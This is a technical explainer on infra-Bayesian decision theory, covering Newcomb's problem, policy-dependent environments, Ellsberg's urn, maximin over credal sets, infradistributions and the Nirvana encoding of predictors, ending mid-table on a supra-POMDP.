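# Infra-Bayesian decision theory and predictors that simulate the agent

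## Predictors that know the agent's policy

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should form beliefs and make choices when the world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe exactly. It grew out of reinforcement learning theory, which studies agents that learn from the observations and rewards that follow their actions. It can be applied to a family of decision theory puzzles in which another party has worked out in advance what the agent will do and arranged the agent's circumstances accordingly. Newcomb's problem is the best known of these puzzles, and the others are easiest to understand as variations on it.

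### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, including that the predictor is reliable. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time.

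| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the action with the best expected causal consequences. The prediction has already been made, so the agent's choice cannot change it. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

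Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the action that it would be the best news to learn it had taken. If the agent takes one box, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, the box is 99% likely to be empty, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

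EDT and CDT both maximize expected utility and differ only in how they set up the hypothetical. EDT conditions on the action as it would on any other evidence. CDT intervenes on the action, so the agent imagines changing it and its causal effects while holding everything else fixed, including the prediction. Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* that Newcomb's problem is underspecified. One-boxers assume that the prediction depends probabilistically on the choice, two-boxers assume that the two are independent, and no single probability model satisfies both assumptions. They quote Nozick, who found that nearly everyone thinks the answer is obvious but that people split about evenly on what it is.

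### Environments that take the policy as an input

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the predictor's reliability by supposing that it builds some representation of the agent, which might be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. They compare the agent and its representation to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum without any signal passing between them. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Vanessa Kosoy, one of the two developers of infra-Bayesianism, described the extreme case, in which an entity called Omega has a computer big enough to simulate the agent outright. If the agent is deterministic and the simulation is exact, the forecast must match the choice.

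Omega can also run the copy on inputs that the real agent will never receive, so it can learn the agent's whole policy, the rule that determines which action the agent takes after every possible sequence of observations. In Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing informative before it chooses, so there are only two possible policies. An agent that sees one of two signals and then picks one of two actions has four possible policies, and Omega may reward or punish it for what it would have done after seeing the other signal.

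Standard reinforcement learning leaves no room for this. In the usual set-up, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lays out, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the response depends on the history of actions and responses so far. Two agents that have behaved identically up to now can expect identical treatment. In a policy-dependent environment they cannot. Let Π be the set of policies, O the set of observations, O* the set of observation sequences that can precede the end of the problem (the empty sequence among them) and ΔO the set of probability distributions over O. A problem with a simulating predictor is then a map

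ν : Π × O* → ΔO,

where ν(π, o₁…oₙ) is the distribution of the next observation for an agent that has policy π and has seen o₁ to oₙ. Past actions do not appear as a separate input, because a deterministic policy and the observations together fix them. Running π through ν step by step generates a probability distribution over complete histories, written νπ. Given a utility function U on histories, a policy is optimal for ν if no other policy has a higher expected value of U under its own νπ.

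In Newcomb's problem with an exact predictor, under ν the one-boxing policy yields $1,000,000 and the two-boxing policy yields $1,000, both with certainty. With the 99% predictor, the expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, as in the evidential calculation. One-boxing is optimal under ν in both versions.

Restricting the agent to deterministic policies is less limiting than it may seem. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), the founding post by Alexander Appel (Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy, places any coin or random-number generator in the environment, where the agent can choose to consult it. The model can then represent a generator that is biased or that a predictor can read.

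Policy-dependence does not require a superhuman predictor. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a test has a car drive cautiously on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers cannot tell which. The test may well favour caution. But once a whole fleet is known for caution, other drivers start to cut the cars off, and journeys become much longer than the test suggested. The drivers are responding to the policy, while the test varied only the actions. Software can pose the same difficulty more directly. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that simulate the agent and base their outputs on its hypothetical behaviour.

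### Policy selection as the standard

Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends choosing the policy that is best as judged before any observation, and following it whatever the agent then sees. For a problem in the form of a map ν, that is the optimal policy just defined. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory is closely related, and Wei Dai's 2009 work is one of its forerunners. An agent following this theory asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, and treats the predictor's model as a second place where the same procedure runs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare single actions in most of their paper, but they say their preferred version compares whole policies.

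Policy selection and EDT agree in Newcomb's problem but disagree about the smoking lesion. In that puzzle, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival $1,000,000. A simple EDT agent abstains, since smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Refined versions of EDT smoke, but they also two-box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a lesion contains no model of the agent's decision, so the risk of cancer is the same whether or not the agent smokes, and smoking leaves the agent $1,000 better off.

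To write down ν, however, someone must first specify which features of the world depend on the policy and which merely correlate with it. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for learning this from observation, and they call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The problem is easy to miss in the standard puzzles because the reader is told what Omega does with its prediction.

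A committed causal theorist rejects the standard itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. It may be rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition before the prediction, but still irrational to one-box once the boxes are in place. On this view, two-boxing is rational even if the predictor is perfect, because a one-boxer who receives $1 million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, a paper in *Erkenntnis*, treats the contrary intuition about infallible predictors as a cognitive illusion.

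Yudkowsky and Soares concede that one can always invent a problem that pays people for deciding badly, for instance by rewarding whoever picks the alphabetically first option because it comes first. But Newcomb's predictor pays according to the choice it foresees, however the agent arrives at it. They add that a CDT agent would commit itself to one-boxing if given the chance before the prediction. Neither point will persuade someone who judges an act with the contents of the box held fixed. Still, both camps accept that one-boxers leave richer, and a causal theorist can accept the ranking by reading "optimal for ν" as "the disposition most worth having in advance".

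### Why an ordinary Bayesian learner is badly placed

The puzzles specify ν in advance. An ordinary Bayesian agent that had to learn ν from experience would start with a prior over hypotheses, each of which is a standard environment that maps a history of actions and observations to a distribution over the next observation. The agent's policy is not an input to these environments, so, as Kosoy told Filan, "it's going to predict what I will do" is not a legitimate hypothesis of this type.

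Newcomb's problem alone causes little difficulty here. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary decision process can model a predictor that forecasts the action with a fixed accuracy. When the predictor is exact, the hypothesis "one box pays a million, two boxes pay a thousand" fits everything the agent will see, though it gets the causal structure wrong. Difficulty arises when an observation that comes before the action depends on what the action would be. An ordinary environment must give that observation a probability that doesn't depend on the later action, so no single ordinary environment can match ν for every policy.

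Learners that estimate the value of each action without using hypotheses have a different problem. In the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues formalize, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent one-boxes. One-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p, so two-boxing pays 5 more at any fixed p. Yet the agent's policy earns 5 + 5p on average, which is highest at p = 1, when the agent always one-boxes. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner keeps trying every action and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a policy whose actions are all best given that policy. Always two-boxing is the only such policy here. A learner that stops exploring can keep one-boxing, but only because it never finds out what two-boxing would pay.

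Even if the Bayesian's hypotheses took the policy as an input, a deeper problem would remain with realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. (If the prior also gives that environment a probability above zero, the prior has a "grain of truth".) Under this assumption, the learner's predictions about the results of the policy it is following converge to the truth, but without it they may not. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb 2025) gives the example of a learner that assumes a sequence of flips comes from a coin of fixed but unknown bias. If the sequence strictly alternates, the learner settles on a probability of 1/2 for heads, which is wrong but tolerable. If the sequence runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast never settles. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability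 of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not occur at all in the next run.

A world that contains a simulating predictor cannot be realizable for the agent being simulated. Gelb argues that if Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then a perfect model of Omega would include a perfect model of Bob, which Bob cannot have. Kosoy gives two reasons why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. First, an agent that could consult an exact forecast of its own action could do the opposite. Second, an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any one of them and cannot be in its own hypothesis space. She therefore regards predictors as a special case of non-realizability.

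A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that learning requires such models. In the commenter's example, an unknown function returns either the size of the largest fully connected group of points in a graph or the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are infeasible to compute in general. Yet a learner that can choose the graph can identify the function with one query by submitting a graph in which every point connects to every other. The first function would return the total number of points, and the second would return one. A reply in the thread called such cases contrived and said it is extremely implausible that a hypothesis class could be specifiable by people, feasible for a machine to learn, and also contain an exact description of the universe.

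That seems right about exact descriptions. But the commenter also has a point, because Bob only needs to know that Omega's predictions come true in order to choose well. Infra-Bayesianism can represent this kind of partial knowledge. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions that share some property, and the agent judges each policy by its worst case over the set.

Kosoy and Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published the theory in August 2020 after about five months of joint work. It developed from Kosoy's research programme on learning theory for AI alignment and replaced her earlier posts on "incomplete models". By their own account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel fleshed out the proof sketches and wrote everything up. The sets of distributions come from imprecise probability, an older field that Kosoy told Filan she had hardly read when she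 had the idea. Kosoy and Appel now call their 2020 notation obsolete and send newcomers to a later series by Gelb. The theory was almost entirely unimplemented until Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learner, reported in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). Their tests included Newcomb's problem.

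## How an infra-Bayesian agent represents uncertainty and chooses

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before drawing one ball at random, the agent may choose a bet that pays $100 if the ball is a colour named in the bet. Daniel Ellsberg, who published the puzzle in 1961, reported that people often prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow".

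No single probability distribution can produce both preferences. Someone who prefers red to black must think black less likely than red. But the "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" bets both win on yellow, so someone who prefers "black or yellow" must think black more likely than red. People who choose this way seem to avoid bets whose odds they don't know. The economist Frank Knight distinguished such cases from ordinary risk in 1921, and uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities is now called Knightian uncertainty.

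An infra-Bayesian agent can keep every distribution that fits what it knows. Let b be the probability of black. The set is

K = {(1/3, b, 2/3 − b) : 0 ≤ b ≤ 2/3},

where the three entries are the probabilities of red, black and yellow. K is a credal set, which means a closed convex set of probability distributions, any of which may be the true one. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. A real urn allows only 61 compositions, while K also includes all the values of b in between. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that filling the gaps never changes a decision. The expected payoff under a mixture is an average of the expected payoffs under its components, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them.

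The agent values each option by its lowest expected payoff over the set and takes the option for which this is highest. This is the maximin rule:

a* = argmaxₐ min_{P∈K} E_P[r(a, s)],

where r(a, s) is the payoff of option a in state s, here the colour of the ball.

| Bet | Expected payoff | With the single prior b = 1/3 | Worst case over K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 × 1/3 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
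| Black | $100 × b | $33.33 | $0 (at b = 0) |
| Red or yellow | $100 × (1 − b) | $66.67 | $33.33 (at b = 2/3) |
| Black or yellow | $100 × 2/3 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Maximin produces Ellsberg's pattern of choices. An agent with the single prior b = 1/3 is indifferent within each pair of bets. An agent with any other single prior favours black in both comparisons or disfavours it in both.

The worst composition depends on the bet. The bet on black does worst if the urn has no black balls, and "red or yellow" does worst if it has no yellow ones. It is as if an adversary, whom infra-Bayesians call Murphy, filled the urn after hearing the agent's choice. In Kosoy's thesis, this adversary is only a mathematical way to express aversion to the unquantifiable part of the uncertainty, unlike the opponent in a game, who is a real agent or algorithm. Murphy chooses only the distribution, not the ball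 drawn. If Murphy could choose the ball, all four bets would be worth nothing, since each has a losing colour.

The size of the set determines how cautious the agent is. Kosoy works through Ellsberg's other version of the puzzle, which has one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Subjects usually price a $100 bet on the unknown urn lower than one on the known urn, whichever colour they bet on. If the agent lets the probability of red in the unknown urn range from 1/2 − t to 1/2 + t, it values a bet on either colour at $100 × (1/2 − t). That is $40 for t = 0.1 and nothing for complete ignorance, where t = 1/2. With any single prior, the values of the two bets would add up to $100.

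Tossing a coin can also help a maximin agent. Suppose the agent has to bet on black alone or yellow alone in the 90-ball urn. Each bet has a worst-case expected payoff of $0. If a fair coin decides between them, the expected payoff is ½ × $100b + ½ × $100(2/3 − b) = $33.33, whatever the proportion b of black balls. An agent with a single prior could never gain by tossing the coin. The maximin agent loses its gain if the credal set includes distributions in which the colour of the ball depends on the toss, because Murphy can then bring the worst case back to $0.

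### From urns to environments

For an agent that acts over time, a hypothesis is a set of environments, and the set expresses some property that the world has. If the set is E, the utility function is U and μπ is the distribution over histories that policy π generates in environment μ, the value of the policy under the hypothesis is

V(π) = min_{μ∈E} E_{μπ}[U].

Suppose an environment outputs one bit at a time, and before each bit the agent may bet $1 at even odds on its value or stay out. Under the hypothesis, every even-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.7, whatever came before, and the odd-numbered bits are unrestricted. The set then includes environments where the odd bits are all zeros, others where they come from a program far too large for the agent to run, and others where they depend on the agent's earlier bets. Betting on 1 at an even step gains $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40 on average.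 Any policy that bets on odd bits loses all of those bets in some environment in the set. The maximin policy therefore bets on 1 at every even step and stays out at every odd step, which guarantees an average gain of $0.40 for every two bits.

The hypothesis is true if the real environment is anywhere in the set, and the agent's real expected utility is then at least V(π). The agent can therefore hold a true hypothesis about a world it cannot fully describe, which is how the theory handles the failure of realizability.

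A hypothesis is useful only if it restricts Murphy in a way that the agent can exploit. Appel gave two examples in the discussion of the founding post. In one, Murphy fixes the bias of a coin at the start, so the agent can estimate it from past flips and forecast well in the long run. In the other, Murphy chooses the bias again before each flip, so past flips carry no information about the next one and no strategy helps.

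Different sets of environments can represent the same hypothesis. For example, a set might contain one environment that always returns outcome 0 and another that always returns outcome 1. Adding a third, in which the outcome copies the agent's action (0 or 1), doesn't change the hypothesis, because whatever the agent does, the third environment behaves exactly like one of the other two. To remove this redundancy, infra-Bayesians define a hypothesis as a map from each policy to the set of distributions over histories that it could lead to. Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* calls these maps causal laws, or crisp causal laws if the sets are credal sets. Because the map's input is the whole policy, a hypothesis in this form can represent a predictor that responds to the policy.

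### Measures with a constant, and measures with missing mass

Credal sets are enough for a single decision. Once the agent has observed something, however, it also needs to know how probable each distribution made that observation and what it would have obtained had the observation been different. An infradistribution stores both. Aryal and colleagues give a version for finitely many outcomes, in which each member of the set is a pair (λμ, c). Here μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor, and c ≥ 0 is a constant amount of utility. The pair gives a utility function f the value

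λ E_μ[f] + c,

and the infradistribution gives f the lowest value over all its pairs. A credal set is the special case in which every pair has λ = 1 and c = 0. By convention, a utility function that is 0 everywhere has the value 0, and one that is 1 everywhere has the value 1.

For example, an infradistribution over two outcomes, x and y, might be generated by two pairs. Pair M has λ = 1 and c = 0 and puts all its probability on x. Pair N has λ = ½ and c = ½ and puts all its probability on y. N could describe a world in which the agent had an even chance of ending up elsewhere, where it would have had utility 1. Policy A gets utility 0.6 at x and 0 at y, and policy B gets 0.4 at x and 1 at y.

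| Policy | Value under M | Value under N | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | ½ × 0 + ½ = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | ½ × 1 + ½ = 1 | 0.4 |

The agent chooses A. Without the constant, A's value under N would be 0 and B's would be 0.5, so the agent would choose B, with an overall value of 0.4 against 0 for A.

An infradistribution contains infinitely many pairs, but Aryal and colleagues need to store only its corner points, because a mixture of pairs never has a lower value than the lowest-valued pair in it. For Ellsberg's urn, the corner points are the distributions with b = 0 and b = 2/3.

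*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses the newer notation, which drops the constant and replaces utilities with losses between 0 and 1, so the worst case is a maximum. Each member of the set is a contribution, which assigns every outcome a number from 0 to 1, with the numbers adding up to at most 1. A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that is also downward-closed, meaning that for each contribution it contains, it also contains every contribution with smaller numbers. A policy's expected loss is the highest expected loss under any contribution in the set. Downward closure never changes this maximum, because smaller numbers give smaller losses.

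The example translates directly if loss is 1 minus utility. M becomes the contribution (1, 0), with its full mass on x, and N becomes (0, ½), with half the mass missing. Policy A has losses of 0.4 at x and 1 at y, so its expected loss is the larger of 0.4 and ½ × 1, which is 0.5. Policy B has losses of 0.6 and 0, so its expected loss is the larger of 0.6 and 0, which is 0.6. The agent wants the smaller expected loss and again chooses A. Both numbers are 1 minus the worst-case utilities in the table. In general, for a contribution θ with total mass m, a loss function L and the utility u = 1 − L,

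1 − Σ θ(x)L(x) = Σ θ(x)u(x) + (1 − m).

The missing mass 1 − m serves as the constant and counts as if it earned the maximum utility. Gelb interprets it as the probability of a logical contradiction. The agent incurs no loss from a contradiction, so Murphy, who wants the loss to be high, gains nothing by steering towards one. In problems with a predictor, the contradiction is that the agent acts against the prediction. The older notation handles this case with an imaginary reward called Nirvana.

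Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, asked what fact about the world could make one of these more general sets the right one. A credal set is right if it contains the true distribution. Kosoy replied that the general objects are fuzzy sets, to which a distribution can belong to some degree. For a supracontribution, the degree is the largest p ≤ 1 for which p times the distribution is in the set. In the example, certainty of x belongs to degree 1 and certainty of y to degree ½. If a policy's expected loss over the set is ℓ and the true distribution belongs to degree p, the policy's true expected loss is at most ℓ/p. So policy A, with ℓ = 0.5, has a loss of at most 0.5 if x is certain and at most 1 if y is certain. The guarantee weakens gradually as the degree falls, whereas a credal set gives the same guarantee for every distribution inside it and none for those outside.

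### Weighing several hypotheses

Each hypothesis has its own worst case, but the agent can still give the hypotheses themselves ordinary prior probabilities. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and gives the policy the value Vᵢ(π), the value under the mixture is

V(π) = Σ wᵢVᵢ(π).

Murphy chooses separately within each hypothesis and does not influence the weights. Aryal and colleagues contrast this classical mixture with a Knightian mixture, which pools the sets without weights and takes the lowest value in the pool.

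Probability-weighted and Knightian mixtures differ greatly if one of the hypotheses is very bad. Suppose the agent gives 95% probability to a normal world and 5% to one in which a meteor kills it whatever it does. In a probability-weighted mixture, the meteor hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice. A hypothesis in which the agent gets bliss whatever it does wouldn't affect the choice either. In a Knightian mixture, the agent would value every policy as if the meteor were certain, so it would be indifferent between all of them.

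A commenter on the founding post objected that a doomed agent still has choices that matter, such as saying goodbye. Suppose that working as usual is worth 0.70 in the normal world and 0 under the meteor, while spending the day on farewells is worth 0.60 and 0.02. The classical mixture gives 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 for working and 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.571 for farewells. The Knightian mixture gives 0 for working and 0.02 for farewells, so an agent using it would spend every day on farewells. Appel accepted this for full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor. With prior weights, he said, the meteor would affect behaviour only where preparing for it sacrificed very little value in the normal world.

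A commenter on Gelb's series asked how an agent could justify the weights, or probabilities, it gives its hypotheses when the full truth is not among them. Kosoy answered that the true environment probably has some simplified description among the hypotheses. One could start from a prior that favours simple but intractable descriptions and replace each with a tractable set that contains it. She added that the weights can also be read as priorities, because an agent that does well on the weighted average has to do well on the hypotheses with large weights, though it may take longer to learn the complex ones. Under that reading, the weights do not have to be degrees of belief.

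### The dispute over worst-case reasoning

Shah also asked why the agent should assume the worst within a hypothesis, since he saw nothing in the theory that required it. He thought risk aversion was the obvious justification, but human risk aversion is quite different from literal worst-case reasoning, and none of the results seemed to depend on it. He suspected that many rules would work as long as they did not average over the set. He also suggested that an agent that assumed the best would behave the same way in Newcomb's problem if a failed prediction counted as infinitely bad instead of infinitely good. Kosoy agreed about Newcomb's problem, so the result there cannot justify the worst-case rule.

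Kosoy defended the rule by arguing that worst-case values are guarantees. If the agent can learn which of its hypotheses hold, then in the long run it gets at least the utility that any true hypothesis guarantees. Best-case values provide no comparable guarantee. In the example with the bits, an agent that assumed the best case would bet on every odd bit and value each bet at $1, though it might lose every time. Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee one might want can be expressed as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis whose worst case the agent maximizes. The theorem would answer Shah's suspicion about other rules, but readers of the exchange had no proof to check.

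Other commenters thought the rule too pessimistic. One pointed out that he might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but he did not choose his plans based on how they would turn out if he did. Another imagined that an agent that understood all of physics except one particle would treat the particle as an enemy, suspect that experimental data had taken over the laboratory's computer, and blow up the laboratory. Kosoy replied to both that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses and does not begin in complete Knightian uncertainty. One hypothesis may limit the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds, so it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

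Shah raised a harder case, in which another agent chooses the odd bits and seems slightly more likely to choose 1. A sensible person might bet a little on 1, but an agent that treats the odd bits as completely unknown would never bet on them. Appel answered that a second hypothesis could describe the pattern. The agent could then bet on the odd bits for a while and stop if it kept losing.

Suppose the second hypothesis has a weight of only 2%, and that under it each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The agent bets $1 on 1 at each of 1,000 odd steps but stops if it is ever $10 down. Under the second hypothesis it gains about $800, because a run of losses that bad is extremely unlikely. Under complete ignorance it loses at most $10. The weighted total is 0.02 × $800 − 0.98 × $10, or about $6, so the agent should bet. If it could bet on only one odd bit, the total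 would be 0.02 × $0.80 − 0.98 × $1, a loss of about 96 cents, so it should not bet.

The charge of pessimism is therefore fair against an agent with one coarse hypothesis, but much weaker against an agent with many finer ones and a long time to learn. Much then depends on the choice of hypotheses. Appel conceded in the same discussion that nobody had yet worked out which kinds of hypothesis allow an agent to converge on good behaviour. Another critic noted that most of what people fail to understand affects their plans like random noise, which sometimes helps. For example, a student who scores below 20% on a quiz with five options per question would do better by guessing. An infra-Bayesian agent can take advantage of such noise only if it has a hypothesis in which the noise really is random.

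Kosoy later asked which other decision rules allow an agent to learn. She counts a class of hypotheses as learnable under a rule if a sufficiently patient agent can do almost as well, by the rule's own measure, as one that knew from the start which hypothesis held. Maximin passes this test for some natural classes. So does Hurwicz's rule, which values an option at t times its best case plus 1 − t times its worst. (In Ellsberg's urn, Hurwicz's rule gives the usual preferences for any t below ½.) Rules that treat Murphy as a helper also seem to pass, though Kosoy finds them uninteresting. Adding up the worst cases of two different reward functions gives a rule that fails in general. Whether any other rules pass is an open problem, and she thinks a negative answer would give a new justification for maximin. Maximin differs from the other rules that pass because its values are lower bounds on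 what the agent will actually obtain.

### Earlier theories of imprecise probability

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" and the statistician Peter Walley with a general theory built around such sets. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule from axioms about preferences in 1989, under the name maxmin expected utility. Their distinctive axiom requires that if someone is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, the coin toss between black and yellow turned two bets worth $0 each into one worth $33.33. For a one-off choice with a credal set, the infra-Bayesian agent follows exactly their rule.

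Other theories keep the set of distributions but judge each option by its worst regret instead of its worst payoff. Regret here is the difference between an option's payoff and the payoff the best available option would have given. Halpern and Leung's *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) defines a rule called minimax expected regret, which calculates each option's expected regret under every distribution in the set and chooses the option whose highest expected regret is lowest. In Ellsberg's urn, the rule's choice depends on which bets are available.

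| Bets on offer | Worst regret, red | Worst regret, black | Worst regret, yellow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, black | $66.67 | $33.33 | not offered | Black |
| Red, black, yellow | $66.67 | $100 | $100 | Red |

If only red and black are on offer, betting on red brings a regret of $100 whenever the ball is black, which may have a probability as high as 2/3. Betting on black brings that regret only when the ball is red, which has a probability of 1/3, so the agent bets on black. If yellow is also on offer, every losing bet brings a regret of $100, and the agent switches to red even though it would not bet on yellow. Maximin chooses red in both cases. Kosoy has remarked that the regret rule reduces to maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the utility function.

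Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, had already refined the rule by giving each distribution a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplying its expected regret by that weight. The rule reduces to minimax expected regret if all the weights are 1, and to ordinary expected utility if there is only one distribution. The agent updates the weights by likelihood, so its ambiguity can shrink as evidence comes in. Suppose the agent in the urn problem draws a yellow ball and puts it back. That draw was less likely under compositions with a higher probability b of black, so each composition's weight becomes 1 − 1.5b. If the agent must now bet on red or black, the worst weighted regret is $16.67 for red and $33.33 for black, so it prefers red.

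Infra-Bayesianism uses closely related weights. Under maximin, weighting payoffs directly would let the distributions that fit the evidence least determine the choice, because scaling down a distribution's payoffs makes it look worse. Halpern and Leung avoid this by weighting regrets, for which smaller numbers are better. Infra-Bayesianism avoids it by weighting losses, or by adding the constant when it works with utilities. A set of weighted distributions generates a supracontribution, and if regrets are put on a scale from 0 to 1, the weighted rule computes the same maximum as the infra-Bayesian rule, with regret in place of loss.

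The use of Knightian uncertainty in decision-making was already in the literature before infra-Bayesianism, as Kosoy pointed out when Shah described it as the theory's contribution. The early posts listed the update rule for infradistributions as an innovation, but Kosoy has since acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between actions. She says the new parts are the combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, including its guarantees for learners, and the application to problems such as Newcomb's.

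Infra-Bayesian decision theory differs most clearly from earlier work when the agent has to learn which set it is facing. Robust reinforcement learning also plans for the worst model in a set, but Aryal and colleagues point out that its models typically do not depend on the agent's policy. In smoothed online learning, an adversary must choose from a credal set that the learner knows in advance. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* studies learners that have to discover the set by repeatedly choosing among options and observing the results. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* takes one of the most general known theories of how quickly a learner can close the gap between its results and what it could have been guaranteed, and extends it to such problems.

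## Newcomb's problem with an opaque box

In the 2021 AXRP interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes, like Newcomb's problem". The worst-case rule alone does not solve Newcomb's problem. If the agent is in complete Knightian uncertainty about whether the opaque box is full, its credal set contains every probability q of a full box, from 0 to 1. The expected payoff is q × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for two-boxing, so the worst cases are $0 and $1,000. A maximin agent therefore takes both boxes, and if the predictor is exact, it receives $1,000.

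Narrowing the range of q does not change the ranking. If q is at least 0.9, the worst case is $900,000 for one-boxing and $901,000 for two-boxing. The same q is worst for both actions, so two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever the range. Like causal decision theory, a set of this kind holds the contents of the box fixed while the agent compares its actions, so it leaves out the fact that the contents match the choice.

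### One environment for each prediction

Appel and Kosoy expressed this fact using ordinary environments, which respond only to the agent's actions. They start from the map ν, which specifies what happens to an agent with each policy. For each policy ρ, they define a separate environment e(ρ) in which ρ is hard-coded as Omega's prediction. As long as the agent acts as ρ would, its observations follow what ν specifies for ρ. If it ever takes an action that ρ would not take, it goes to Nirvana, an imaginary outcome of infinite reward.

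The hypothesis is the set of all these environments, and the value of a policy π is

V(π) = min_{ρ∈Π} E_{e(ρ)π}[U],

where e(ρ)π is the distribution over histories that π generates in e(ρ). Newcomb's problem has two policies and therefore two environments.

| | One-boxing hard-coded | Two-boxing hard-coded | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
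| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy avoids any environment in which the agent would reach Nirvana. The agent never reaches Nirvana in the environment whose hard-coded policy is its own, so Murphy can always choose that one. One-boxing then guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

The same reasoning applies to any problem in which every false prediction has some chance of being contradicted. Murphy then always chooses e(π), so V(π) equals the expected utility of π under ν, and the maximin policy is the optimal policy for ν. The reasoning fails if a false prediction concerns a situation that the agent never reaches, as can happen when the boxes are transparent.

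Within each environment, the agent's action has only its ordinary effects and cannot change the box's contents. The prediction depends on the policy only through Murphy's choice of environment, which Appel and Kosoy describe as an "acausal channel".

This encoding also avoids the regress in which an agent has to model a predictor that models the agent. The two environments specify a prediction and a payment for each action, without describing Omega's computer or the copy of the agent inside it. The guarantee holds if the world agrees with e(π) on the histories that the agent's own policy produces. Those histories never include Nirvana, so Nirvana does not have to be real. If a one-boxer finds the box empty, it has observed something impossible in both environments, so the hypothesis is false and the guarantee does not apply.

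### The prediction as a hidden state

In the newer notation, this hypothesis is a state machine called a supra-POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard reinforcement learning model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent's observations may not fully reveal the state. A supra-POMDP replaces the probability distributions for the starting state and the next state with supracontributions, so Murphy can choose from a set at each step.

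For Newcomb's problem, each state consists of a predicted policy and the observations so far. Let π₁ be the one-boxing policy, π₂ the two-boxing policy and λ the empty sequence of observations. Murphy may start the machine in (π₁, λ), in (π₂, λ) or in any mixture of the two. This free choice represents complete uncertainty about the prediction. The agent's action then leads to the following results.

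| State | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (π₁, λ) | Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 with certainty |
| (π₁, λ) | Take both boxes | Zero measure |
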